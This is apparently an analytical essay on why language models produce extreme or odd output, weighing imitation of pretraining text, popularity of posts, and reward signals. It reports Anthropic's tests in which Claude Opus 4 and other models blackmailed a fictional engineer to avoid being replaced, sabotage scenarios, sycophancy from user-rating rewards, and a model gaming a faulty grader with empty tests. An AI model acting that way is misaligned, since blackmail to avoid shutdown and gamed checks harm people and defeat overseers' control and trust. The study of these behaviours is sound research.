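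Later work has found other gaps in the persona selection model. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) notes that it doesn't predict how coherent a character will be after training has changed it. According to *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), narrow harmful training can also make a model worse at keeping characters distinct and consistent. This is a separate effect from giving the model a nastier character.

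### The blackmail tests

The best-studied extreme behaviour of this kind comes from tests by Anthropic. Testers gave Claude Opus 4 access to emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an extramarital affair. Opus 4 often tried to blackmail the engineer by threatening to reveal the affair, according to the report Anthropic published with its Claude 4 models in 2025, which Willison quotes in *Agentic Misalignment*. Anthropic later tested 16 models, including other companies', and the highest blackmail rate was 96% (Nolan, 2025, *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*).

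The company, the engineer and the affair were all fictional. In one version, the model's instructions gave it the goal of serving American interests, and an executive named Kyle was about to have it wiped. A model that chose blackmail reasoned that it could not serve this goal after being decommissioned. It called the plan "an ethical gray area" and went ahead. The instructions supplied a goal, and the emails supplied a threat to that goal and a way to remove the threat. This setup may be enough to produce blackmail in a model that pursues goals ruthlessly, but it is also enough to make blackmail the predictable next event for a model that is writing fiction.

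In *Teaching Claude Why*, published by Anthropic in May 2026, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues considered three possible causes. The training meant to make Claude well behaved might have accidentally rewarded something like blackmail. Training for other purposes, such as improving its abilities, might have had bad side effects. Or the safety training might not have covered this situation, so the model fell back on tendencies it had learned in pretraining.

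Kutasov and colleagues concluded that a gap in Claude 4's safety training was largely responsible for the blackmail. Nearly all of that training had consisted of ordinary chat, in which the model only talks, but the blackmail test made it an agent with an email account. They suggest that Claude treated the prompt as the beginning of a dramatic story and continued it with the behavior that pretraining had led it to expect from an AI. They think it probably learned those expectations from science fiction. On this account, Claude was both continuing a genre and playing the genre's villain.

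### Changing the name and changing the stories

If Claude behaves well because training attached good behaviour to a character called Claude, a different name should weaken the effect. Kutasov and colleagues tested this in a related scenario where the AI has an opportunity to sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name, though it still misbehaved fairly often when the AI was called Claude. This counts somewhat against the idea that Claude's safety training had rewarded such behaviour, since we would then expect the name Claude to increase misbehaviour or make no difference.

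They next tried to change how the model predicted AIs in general would behave. They further trained a base model on fiction about AIs that act in accordance with Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how it wants Claude to think and behave. The fiction came to 14 million tokens (pieces of text, often short words or parts of longer ones), or very roughly a hundred novels. The stories were clearly fictional and weren't about blackmail. After some generic training on chats, the model misbehaved significantly less on Anthropic's tests than one that hadn't been trained on the stories.

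A larger collection worked better, reducing the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. It combined stories with other documents about the constitution, written in the style of blog posts, papers and podcast transcripts. In a related experiment, more than 300 million tokens of such documents cut the rate from over 60% to 25%, and the rate was still falling as the number of tokens grew. Many of the stories in the later experiments showed an AI coping calmly with awkward conversations or setting boundaries. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether that mattered, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have worked as well.

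Newer models did much better on these tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero, but Anthropic had trained it on similar scenarios, and in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 scored 0% without such training, which is more impressive. There is still some doubt about what the zero means, because a model pretrained after Anthropic published its study of the scenario might have read about it and might recognise the test. Kutasov and colleagues ran their experiments on models that had finished pretraining before the study was published, so those models could not have read it. They also say they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests don't cover.

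### Whether the remedy reveals the cause

The fall from 65% to 19% is good evidence that such documents can reduce blackmail, but weaker evidence that other stories caused it, because a remedy can work whatever the cause. In the same investigation, Kutasov and colleagues trained Sonnet 4 on 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. Its average rate of misbehaviour on three tests fell from 22% to about 1%, but this doesn't show that Claude had blackmailed people because it lacked practice at giving such advice. More likely, both remedies strengthened the Assistant's good character, which would help wherever the bad behaviour had come from, even if a badly designed reward had taught the model to blackmail.

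The model trained on the 14 million tokens of stories was also compared only with a model that skipped that stage, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of stories about well-behaved AIs from the effect of extra fiction of any kind. Testing the idea about science fiction would require removing science fiction from pretraining and seeing whether the blackmail declined.

Kutasov and colleagues also argued against the two explanations that attribute the misbehaviour to training. When they continued with reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, misbehaviour kept falling, even in a model that had not been trained on the special documents. But they used a smaller class of model, and the exercises were all aimed at making it harmless. The result suggests that those exercises did not reward blackmail, but it is weak evidence about side effects from training in coding or other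 skills, which the run did not include.

One experiment gives better evidence that there was a gap. The researchers added descriptions of tools the model could use, and more varied instructions, to ordinary safety exercises. The tools were never useful for the task and the users' requests stayed the same, yet the model improved faster on the tests. This makes sense if the earlier safety training had been too closely tied to plain chat. The experiment doesn't show what the model falls back on when the training doesn't apply.

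Anthropic also has an interest in the answer, because the company would rather find that science fiction filled a gap than that its reward scheme taught blackmail. Outsiders can't rerun the work without the company's base models and training data. Kutasov and colleagues do report less convenient results. Training Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in similar scenarios only reduced the average rate of misbehavior from 22% to 15%. They warn that training directly against a test can hide a problem without removing it, and admit that they don't fully understand why several of their methods work.

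### Models trained on different text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), who work outside Anthropic, tested the influence of pretraining more directly in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four small models from scratch, varying only the material about AI in the training text. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed, from technical papers to films about murderous computers. For the other two, they added many artificial documents, about 1% of the total, about AIs facing high-stakes decisions. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

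The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of questions, each posing a dilemma with two possible actions. The bad action always had some appeal, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The artificial documents covered the scenarios in the questions drawn from articles, but not the ones drawn from textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any post-training.

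| What the model read about AI | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Removing discussion of AI from the training data made the models choose better, and adding good examples helped far more, even on scenarios the documents had not covered. This is good evidence that training text about AIs affects how a model acts when told it is an AI. It supports the general idea behind Anthropic's explanation, but the filter removed so much that we can't say how much science fiction contributed to the bad choices.

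The evidence that bad examples make models worse is weak. The extra documents about badly behaved AIs made no difference on the textbook questions. On the article questions, they raised the rate at which models chose the bad action to 51%, but a model choosing at random between two actions would score 50%. A model that had taken on the character of a scheming AI should have chosen the bad action well over half the time.

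After post-training, the model that had read the extra bad examples behaved better than the one that had read ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away, as other researchers have found. Marks and colleagues cite the Tice study as showing that more descriptions of malign AIs lead to a more malign assistant after post-training, but that was true only of some versions in which the bad examples came late in training. The benefit of good examples lasted better. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the post-trained model that had read them chose the bad action 9% of the time, against 34% for the model that had read ordinary text.

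Fiction also had less effect on these models than on Claude. Tice and colleagues tried old novels rewritten to include a virtuous AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, but these worked much less well than documents describing what an AI did in a high-stakes situation and why. The researchers suggest that most of a novel is about other things, and that their models may have been too small to apply the lesson elsewhere. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest commercial ones, and were tested on two-option questions, which are very different from writing a blackmail email.

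Kutasov and colleagues' third explanation is plausible, and probably the best of the three for the blackmail. Pretraining gives a model expectations about how AIs behave, and those expectations can affect its choices in situations that safety training doesn't cover. It is still unknown how much of the blackmail came from stories about wicked machines, and how much from stories about people or from the goal in the instructions.

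### What imitation rules out

Each kind of imitation rules out some outputs, so we can test imitation as an explanation if we say beforehand which kind we mean. If we choose a precedent afterwards, the explanation can never fail, because the internet contains everyone from saints to blackmailers and we can find a precedent for whatever a model writes. Many comments under viral screenshots have this problem.

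If a model is copying word for word, any long passage it produces should have a source. If it is continuing a genre, its behaviour should change with the framing. For example, if someone rewrote the blackmail emails as dull support tickets with the same facts, and models blackmailed just as often, the thriller framing would not be the explanation. If a model is simulating a character, its traits should appear in more than one narrow setting, and its behaviour should resemble that of some person or fictional being.

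Marks and colleagues accept that sufficiently alien behaviour would count against their account, but they excuse a good deal of odd behaviour. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect, then that it was correct, and apologised for the confusion, which few people would do. Marks and colleagues compare the model to an actor who has received inconsistent stage directions and tries but fails to make the character believable. This is reasonable for slips in arithmetic, but a defender could excuse almost any behaviour this way. Marks and colleagues do rule out this excuse for text that serves some purpose other than portraying the character, as when a novelist hides coded messages in the dialogue.

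Experiments on training data are harder to explain away, because the researchers have to change the text before they see the result. If removing discussion of AI had made no difference to Tice and colleagues' models, that would have counted against imitation as an explanation. The bad examples did not affect the models' answers to the textbook questions, which is evidence against a simple version of that explanation, in which models become whatever they read about.

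Anyone familiar with writing about AI takeover might have guessed in advance that Claude would name paperclips. If Claude had instead named the same obscure goal in run after run, under many different openings, and that goal appeared in no story or essay about AI, imitation would have been a poor explanation. The obvious next step would then have been to look at what its training had rewarded.

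## Whether popular internet text makes models more extreme

People who blame the internet for a model's extreme statements often argue that angry and boastful posts get the most likes, so a model trained on internet text learns to write the same way. This claim is more specific than saying that models imitate their training text, which also includes recipes and tax advice. Researchers can test it by training models on popular and unpopular posts and comparing the results, and one group has tried.

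### How a like could affect a model

The number of likes on a post is not among the words a model learns to predict, unless the page happens to print it. If ℓ(d) is the model's penalty on document d, and n(d) is the number of times d appears in the collection, training lowers the total

Σ n(d) × ℓ(d)

over all documents. A post with 50,000 likes therefore counts no more than an equally long post with none, if each appears once.

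Popularity can still affect a model indirectly. People may copy a popular post, which raises n(d), or quote it in new documents. A developer may use votes to decide which documents to keep, which sets n(d) to zero for the rest. A model trained on many popular posts would also learn whatever style they share.

Developers try to remove repeated text from training data. *Dolma* (2024) describes an open collection of three trillion tokens. Its developers first removed web pages with duplicate addresses, which eliminated 53.2% of documents, and then removed identical documents and repeated paragraphs. They also removed identical Reddit posts, partly to get rid of "copypasta", text that people repeatedly paste as a joke. A viral passage may therefore count only once. These steps don't remove retellings, such as the hundreds of articles about Grok and MechaHitler that are each worded differently.

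### Filters that count votes

The best-known vote filter produced the training text for GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues say they wanted web pages people had already filtered, because filtering them by hand would have been too expensive. They collected pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three karma, Reddit's score based on upvotes and downvotes. This gave them 45 million links and, after cleaning and removing duplicates, slightly over 8 million documents.

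The three-karma rule dropped links that hardly anyone had liked, but it didn't select for viral ones, since it treated a link with three votes the same as a link with 30,000. It also ignored who was voting, so a community that liked extreme material could vote it through the filter. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) examined an open collection built by a similar method and found that links from banned or quarantined Reddit communities were more likely to lead to toxic documents.

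*Dolma* also removed Reddit comments with fewer than three votes, partly because low scores are more common in emotionally charged exchanges. People who blame likes for models' extreme statements assume nearly the opposite. *Dolma* excluded 26,123 banned or adult communities and every comment shorter than 500 characters. It filtered code by popularity too, dropping GitHub projects with few or no stars.

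A newer filter uses votes less directly. *DataComp-LM* (2024) trained a small program to tell good documents from ordinary web pages. Some of the good examples were artificial instructions with answers. The others were questions from ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit community where people ask for simple explanations, each paired with the answer that had the most karma. The program scores every web page by how much its wording resembles these examples, and the developer keeps the pages with the highest scores. *GneissWeb* (2025) reused the program, and *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) still describes the method as an effective way to filter web-scale text.

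Votes influence what a model learns from here, but they are votes for clear explanations. Pages that read like a patient answer to a question such as why the sky is blue are unlikely to be manifestos. The method does make strange mistakes. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) reports that a program trained in the same way gave some nonsensical scripts a 100% chance of being high quality and some well-written, informative texts 0%.

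These collections are openly documented, but the companies behind the best-known chatbots rarely publish theirs. In the open collections, at least, developers have used votes mainly to remove posts nobody liked, and have often removed short posts as well.

### The "Brain Rot" experiment

In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested how training on popular posts from Twitter, now X, affects a model. "Brain rot" is a popular term for what trivial online content supposedly does to people. They published the study in October 2025 and have since revised it.

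The researchers started with a million public posts from 2021 to 2023 and defined a post's popularity as its total of likes, retweets, replies and quotes. Their "junk" posts were shorter than 30 tokens and had a popularity above 500, which put them in the top 3%. The control posts were longer than 100 tokens and had a popularity of zero. Each set contained about 1.22 million tokens. Because the junk posts were shorter, reaching that total took more than 40,000 of them, compared with at most about 12,000 control posts.

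The researchers used four models that had already been through post-training: Llama 3 8B from Meta, and three models from Alibaba's Qwen family with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They trained copies of each model to predict the popular posts, the control posts or a mixture. They then trained each copy on 5,000 examples of instructions and answers so that it would still behave like an assistant. Finally, they gave the models several tests, including TRAIT, in which a model chooses among possible reactions to everyday situations. The table gives two of the trait scores, out of 100. The models in the "No posts" columns received only the instruction training.

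| Model | Psychopathy: no posts | Control posts | Popular posts | Narcissism: no posts | Control posts | Popular posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 | 33.5 | 21.9 | 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 9.8 | 14.2 | 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 9.5 | 4.4 | 12.2 | 20.0 | 19.9 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.5 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 27.4 | 12.0 | 19.9 |

Llama 3 also became less agreeable and more willing to carry out harmful requests after training on popular posts than after training on control posts. Its reasoning was worse too. It got 57.2% of difficult school science questions right after training on popular posts, compared with 72.1% after control posts, mostly because it had stopped working through the problem before answering.

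The psychopathy score was higher after popular posts than after control posts in all four models, and the narcissism score was higher in three. This is some evidence of a real effect, but its size is unclear because the dramatic figures all come from Llama 3. In the two larger Qwen models, the psychopathy scores after popular and control posts differed by about one point.

### What the control posts did

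Training on the control posts, which were long and had no likes, raised Llama 3's psychopathy score from 2.2 to 39.7. That increase is slightly larger than the remaining gap between training on control posts and training on popular ones. Popularity can't explain the increase, since the control posts weren't popular. More likely, further training on almost any data can undo some of the effects of post-training. Xing and colleagues cite earlier research in which even harmless training weakened a model's safety.

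News coverage tended to leave out the effect of unpopular posts. Techdirt's *AI Models Trained On Clickbait Slop Result In AI ‘Brain Rot,’ ‘Hostility’* quoted a report that Llama 3 had gone from almost no signs of psychopathy to extremely high rates. That matches the scores, which rose from 2.2 to 75.7, but the report attributes the whole increase to popular posts, when unpopular ones produced about half of it. Fortune (2025) wrote that the training had brought out a model's "darkest traits", though it also noted that the study had not yet been peer reviewed.

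Another reason for caution is that Llama 3's psychopathy score did not rise consistently with the share of popular posts in the text. More popular posts should produce a bigger rise if they cause the increase. The score was 39.7 with no popular posts, 39.3 at 20%, 29.4 at 50%, 74.1 at 80% and 75.7 at 100%. Narcissism rose more steadily, but most of its increase came between 80% and 100%, when it went from 28.3 to 47.

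The researchers also ran a version in which the AI model GPT-4o-mini sorted posts into junk and high-quality by their content. With only junk posts, Llama 3's psychopathy score was 46.1. Replacing a fifth of them with high-quality posts lowered the score to 9.3, but replacing all of them gave a score of 25.8. Since the score can move 37 points when a fifth of the text changes, researchers would need several training runs per condition to read much into a gap of 36, and the published scores are single values.

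### Length or popularity

In the main comparison, the popular posts were short and the control posts long, so popularity and length changed together. Xing and colleagues defend this by citing marketing research in which shorter tweets drew more engagement. But *AraEngage* (2026), an analysis of Arabic news posts on Facebook, found the highest average engagement for posts of 300–500 characters and posts of more than 1,000. Shorter posts did better only in a model of engagement relative to the number of followers.

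Xing and colleagues also trained Llama 3 on posts selected by popularity alone or by length alone. The model got 54.1% of the science questions right after training on popular posts and 70.7% after unpopular ones. The gap for length was smaller, with 65.2% right after short posts and 75.2% after long ones. So something about popular posts other than their length harmed the model's reasoning.

For harmful requests, by contrast, most of the effect came from the posts' shortness rather than their popularity. The researchers had GPT-4o rate the model's responses, giving more dangerous ones higher scores. The score was 89.8 after training on short posts and 61.2 after long ones, but 71.2 after popular posts and 64.8 after unpopular ones. Of the two results, this one is closer to extreme output. The comparison that separated popularity from length did not include the trait scores, so nobody knows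 which of the two caused Llama 3's narcissism.

The researchers also trained Llama 3 on the same amount of text from randomly chosen posts, and this control makes popularity look even less important. Fewer than 3% of the posts in their collection had a popularity above 500, and about 43% had none.

| Test of Llama 3 8B | No posts | Long posts nobody liked | Random posts | Short popular posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
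| Difficult science questions (% correct) | 77.2 | 72.1 | 66.8 | 57.2 |
| Using information from a long text (score) | 93.9 | 89.7 | 76.4 | 71.0 |
| Response to harmful requests (risk score) | 61.4 | 68.0 | 83.1 | 88.8 |

Training on random posts moved the model's score on harmful requests 79% as far as training on short popular posts did. The figure was 76% on long texts and 52% on science reasoning questions. Xing and colleagues take this as a sign that the damage would also occur if a developer simply scraped Twitter, which seems right. Most of the increase in risk therefore came from something ordinary tweets already had, perhaps just their shortness. Popularity added less, except on the science questions, where it added about as much.

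### Whether the posts taught a nastier character

The models never saw the likes, so popularity could only have affected them through the words. Xing and colleagues compared samples of 5,000 posts and found that the short popular ones were more negative and angrier than the control posts, and used words such as "I" and "me" about four times as often. If the persona account is right, training on such posts should make the Assistant more like the sort of person who writes them, which would fit the higher narcissism score.

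The results for the posts that GPT-4o-mini called junk count against this explanation. Those posts were also angrier, more insulting and more self-referential than the high-quality posts, yet Llama 3 scored lower on narcissism (20.9 against 24.2) and higher on agreeableness (82 against 70.6) after training on them. The popular posts were also not mostly hostile, with an average anger score of 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1. Xing and colleagues call these differences only potential explanations.

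The control posts were also unusual. About a fifth were near-duplicates of one another, compared with roughly 6% of the popular posts. Long, repetitive messages that get no response closely resemble automated advertising. If many of the control posts were ads, the comparison was partly between people and ads, and we would expect people to come out as more self-absorbed.

### From a small model to a chatbot

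Xing and colleagues trained finished models on a concentrated dose of posts and did not intend this to imitate full pretraining. A commercial developer would mix such posts with a vast amount of other text and follow them with extensive post-training. The researchers calculated that social media and similar user-written text made up about 17% of The Pile, a well-known public collection, and possibly very little of that resembles viral tweets. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, a small share of bad examples did no lasting harm after the model went through post-training.

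Post-training might not remove the whole effect, however. When Xing and colleagues gave the damaged Llama 3 ten times as many examples of instructions and answers, its scores on reasoning and harmful requests improved but remained well short of their original levels. But fifty thousand examples is a modest amount, and these were general examples that were not designed to make the model safe.

The researchers also trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on the popular posts. Its accuracy on the difficult science questions, this time without step-by-step reasoning, fell from 57.8% to 52.7%. They reported no trait scores or control group for this run, so it doesn't show whether larger models acquire darker traits. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that adding junk to pretraining text harmed larger models less, but that junk was random strings and shuffled words. A model can easily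 learn to separate gibberish from English, but viral posts are normal English, so the model may have no cue to separate them from other text.

No one seems to have directly replicated the "Brain Rot" result. The closest experiment is in *Experiences Build Characters* (Wang, Zhuang and Liu, 2026), which trained copies of Llama 3 8B on equal amounts of text from fields such as law, medicine and literature. The copies gave different answers to a personality questionnaire, and those trained on text with more commands tended to score as more extraverted. This supports the idea that further training on a body of text can change such scores, but not the claim about popularity, which the experiment didn't vary. Both studies rely on multiple-choice answers, and a model that picks the callous option on a test may never write anything callous to a user.

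The best-supported effect of training on popular posts is a loss of reasoning, which also doesn't resemble the outputs that started this argument very closely. Llama 3 became abrupt and stopped planning its answers, whereas MJ Rathbun researched its target and wrote a long, organised article. Long callout posts can go viral too, and an agent might well have learned to write such articles from them. But no one has yet compared models trained on popular and unpopular essays to measure the effect of popularity.

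## Reward: when training makes striking text pay

Pretraining doesn't score text by how many likes it received, but post-training does score what a model writes. If striking text scored well there, the model could learn to write more of it, regardless of what it read in pretraining. A developer can reward a trait without noticing, though people who suspect that striking text is rewarded usually imagine a company doing it on purpose. OpenAI says it has accidentally rewarded a trait twice, first flattery and later mentions of goblins.

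### How a score can favour a trait nobody chose

In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a household robot that is rewarded for reducing visible clutter and so might hide things in the wrong cabinets. They write that machine-learning methods "often give you what you asked for but not what you wanted".

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that ChatGPT's training combines reward signals from several sources. Whatever the source, each adjustment to the model applies to the whole response, including features that had nothing to do with the score. If playful answers score well and happen to mention goblins more often, mentions of goblins become more common too.

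A small advantage can grow large because training repeats this step many times. Suppose each round multiplies the probability of every response by e^(ηr), where r is its reward and η is the size of the training step, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If responses with some trait score δ higher than those without it, and the scores are otherwise the same, the share p of responses with the trait changes over n rounds as follows:

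pₙ / (1 − pₙ) = p₀ / (1 − p₀) × e^(nηδ)

If the trait starts in one response in 1,000 and each training round raises its odds by 10%, it appears in about 10% of responses after 50 rounds and about 93% after 100. This can happen even if nobody wants it to. Real training is messier, and other reward signals may make the trait less common.

If p₀ is zero, however, the trait never grows, because training can only reward what the model already writes now and then. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers deliberately trained models with biased AI judges. Some judges had a bias about wording, and others gave extra credit to answers that praised themselves. Models learned to exploit both biases, and the biased score kept climbing while a score without the bias levelled off or fell. In two other settings the models did not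 learn to exploit the bias, and the researchers suspect that the rewarded behaviour was too rare for the models to stumble on. Imitation and reward are therefore compatible explanations, since pretraining makes a trait possible and reward can then make it common.

The scores themselves often come from a reward model, a second model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. It gives each answer a number, and the difference between two numbers predicts which answer a person would choose:

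P(first answer preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

A reward model can exaggerate its raters' tastes. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined the data behind several widely used reward models. When only one of two answers was full of jargon, people had only slightly preferred it, choosing it 54.4% of the time. But when the researchers rewrote answers to add needless jargon, the reward models disagreed with most human readers in more than half of the cases. Across the five features studied, including length and vagueness, people were slightly less likely to choose an answer that had the feature (an average correlation of −0.12), while reward models were clearly more likely to choose it (+0.36).

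### The goblins in ChatGPT

In November 2025, after launching its GPT-5.1 model, OpenAI looked into complaints that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but does not give the starting rates. The company was not especially worried at the time. Users later collected examples, including an explanation that ovens are "filthy little goblins" (Mother Jones, *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins*, 2026).

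Mentions of goblins increased again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that they were concentrated in responses from "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Its system prompt described a playful, wise mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so they were about 78 times as common per response under Nerdy as elsewhere.

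OpenAI took this as evidence against a general internet trend. If the model had picked up the habit from people online talking about goblins more, the company would have expected the word to spread more evenly across ChatGPT. Uneven spread is evidence against a trend that affects all of a model's writing alike, but not against imitation of a particular kind of person. A model might have learned from the internet that nerdy people talk about goblins, and then mentioned them when a prompt asked for a nerd.

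The rewards provided more direct evidence. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, it gave higher scores to the outputs with either word.

That figure is a share of datasets and doesn't show how much higher the scores were. The outputs with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, in which case the signal was rewarding playfulness rather than the goblins themselves. This makes little difference to the spread of goblins, since training makes the whole output more likely. Mother Jones attributed the high scores to human evaluators, but OpenAI mentions only a reward signal and doesn't say whether people or a model produced the scores.

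OpenAI also found that mentions of the word rose over the course of training. The prompt alone can't easily explain this, because it stayed the same while the model changed. The timing, the scores and the place where goblins clustered all suggest that the Nerdy reward was the cause. Outsiders cannot check the data, and the post does not describe a model trained without that reward, which would have been the cleanest test. Still, very few explanations of odd model behaviour have this much evidence, and in most viral cases nobody outside the company has seen any scores.

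### From one personality to the others

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But as creature words increased under that prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. A model uses the same parameters under every system prompt, so training it under one prompt can change its behavior under others.

A habit that spreads like this can still look confined to one kind of response. Suppose that 7.8% of Nerdy responses and 0.1% of other responses mentioned a goblin, which would match the 78-fold difference. If training doubled both rates, the gap would widen from 7.7 to 15.4 percentage points. Someone looking only at the gap would conclude that the problem was limited to Nerdy responses, even though ordinary users were also seeing goblins twice as often as before.

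OpenAI thinks a second process made the problem worse. Developers often reuse a model's own outputs for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. Some high-scoring outputs that mentioned goblins became examples, and models trained on them mentioned goblins more often. When OpenAI searched the examples for its next model, GPT-5.5, it found many that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons used in the same way, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

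OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often. The company also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words from its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option, but it still mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. In Codex, OpenAI resorted to instructing the model not to talk about such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". Someone using GPT-5.5 for the first time would have seen it bring up goblins with no prompt to explain why, and might well have taken this for the model's own taste.

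Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tried to reproduce the spread in two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained copies on answers containing the word "goblin", each under a different system prompt, and then tested each copy under other prompts. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit carried over to the other prompts nearly in full. Llama mentioned goblins in 60.1% of answers under the training prompt and 50.5% under the others. When the training prompt asked for a playful mentor, similar to Nerdy's, the gap between those two rates was 61.9 points, so the habit was mostly limited to the training prompt.

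Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model has a default character that influences it under every prompt. If so, training under a prompt that leaves this character largely in place changes the model's behavior under all prompts, while training under a prompt for a very different character has more local effects. Before training, they measured how far the model's internal activity under each prompt was from its default. This distance partly predicted how well a trained trait would stay confined to its training prompt (a correlation of 0.72 in Qwen and 0.59 in Llama, averaged over four traits). On this account, a reward given only under an unusual personality should be fairly safe, but OpenAI's findings don't quite match that.

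Earlier training may explain part of the difference. Zhao and colleagues first taught a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, then trained it to flatter users under particular prompts. The flattery spread more widely, and the average gap fell from 20.7 percentage points to 7.4. OpenAI's models had been through many stages of training, and its recycled examples spread goblins into general use. The two findings also conflict less than they appear to, because ChatGPT's goblins were concentrated under Nerdy too when the gap is measured in percentage points, as Zhao and colleagues measured it.

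These goblin experiments used examples rather than rewards, but in a separate test Zhao and colleagues used rewards to train Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a faulty grader. The grader accepted any testing function the model wrote that ran without an error, so a function that tested nothing earned full marks. After training, the model combined a wrong answer with an empty test in 49.8% of its responses under the training prompt, and in 53.6% under a prompt that explicitly forbade such tricks. It had never done so before training. A modified training method that held the model close to its original behaviour under the default prompt cut the rate to 0.2% or less and kept most of the improvement in programming. So a trait learned from reward need not spread, but a developer may have to act to contain it, and a later instruction may not be enough.

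### When users' ratings became a reward

The flattery episode involved pleasing an audience, which had little to do with the goblins, as far as anyone knows. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and users found it far too agreeable. OpenAI later wrote that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the system prompt on April 27 and began restoring the previous version on April 28.

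The update had introduced a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company believes that its changes, taken together, weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, said more simply that the update relied too much on short-term feedback.

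The ratings were therefore probably a cause of the flattery, but they may not have been enough on their own. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI's early assessment is that each change may have contributed. OpenAI does not report training a version without the ratings to see whether the flattery went away.

The checks before release also failed to stop the flattery. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy at that stage and released the model because of the users' response. If the same taste for agreement affected both the reward and the trial, then the trial was likely to approve a model trained to be liked.

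Replacing users with AI judges would not obviously help. Bharadwaj and colleagues took 100 questions in which a user states an opinion, and compared ordinary answers with versions rewritten to agree more warmly. Commercial models acting as judges chose the flattering version roughly 75–85% of the time, while human readers chose it about half the time. But the human readers were judging flattery aimed at someone else, and ChatGPT users may be more easily swayed when they rate praise of their own ideas.

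This is the clearest public case of audience approval becoming a reward and changing a well-known chatbot. The chatbot became more agreeable, which is nearly the opposite of producing manifestos. One person in a private conversation usually rewards agreement, and would dislike a dramatic announcement about the end of humanity in reply to an ordinary request. If that person is already angry, agreement can fuel the anger, a problem OpenAI mentioned. But a reward for approval pushes a model towards whatever its raters approve of, so we have to know who the raters are to predict what it would produce.

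### Competing for likes in a simulation

A crowd choosing between public posts might reward something quite different. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over such crowds. It is the paper people most often need to support the claim that competition for attention makes models dishonest. The name "Moloch" comes from an essay and refers to competition that leaves everyone worse off.

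In the experiment, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Their instructions were to stay faithful to the source. For each of 1,024 products, candidates or articles, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated readers chose between them. GPT-4o-mini played the readers, working from short sketches of characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and an embittered actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*.

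El and Zou then trained each model in two ways. In the first, the model learned to imitate the version most readers had chosen. In the second, which they call text feedback, it also learned to predict what the readers had thought about both versions. This procedure differs from OpenAI's because the losing versions were discarded, but audience choice likewise determines which outputs become more likely.

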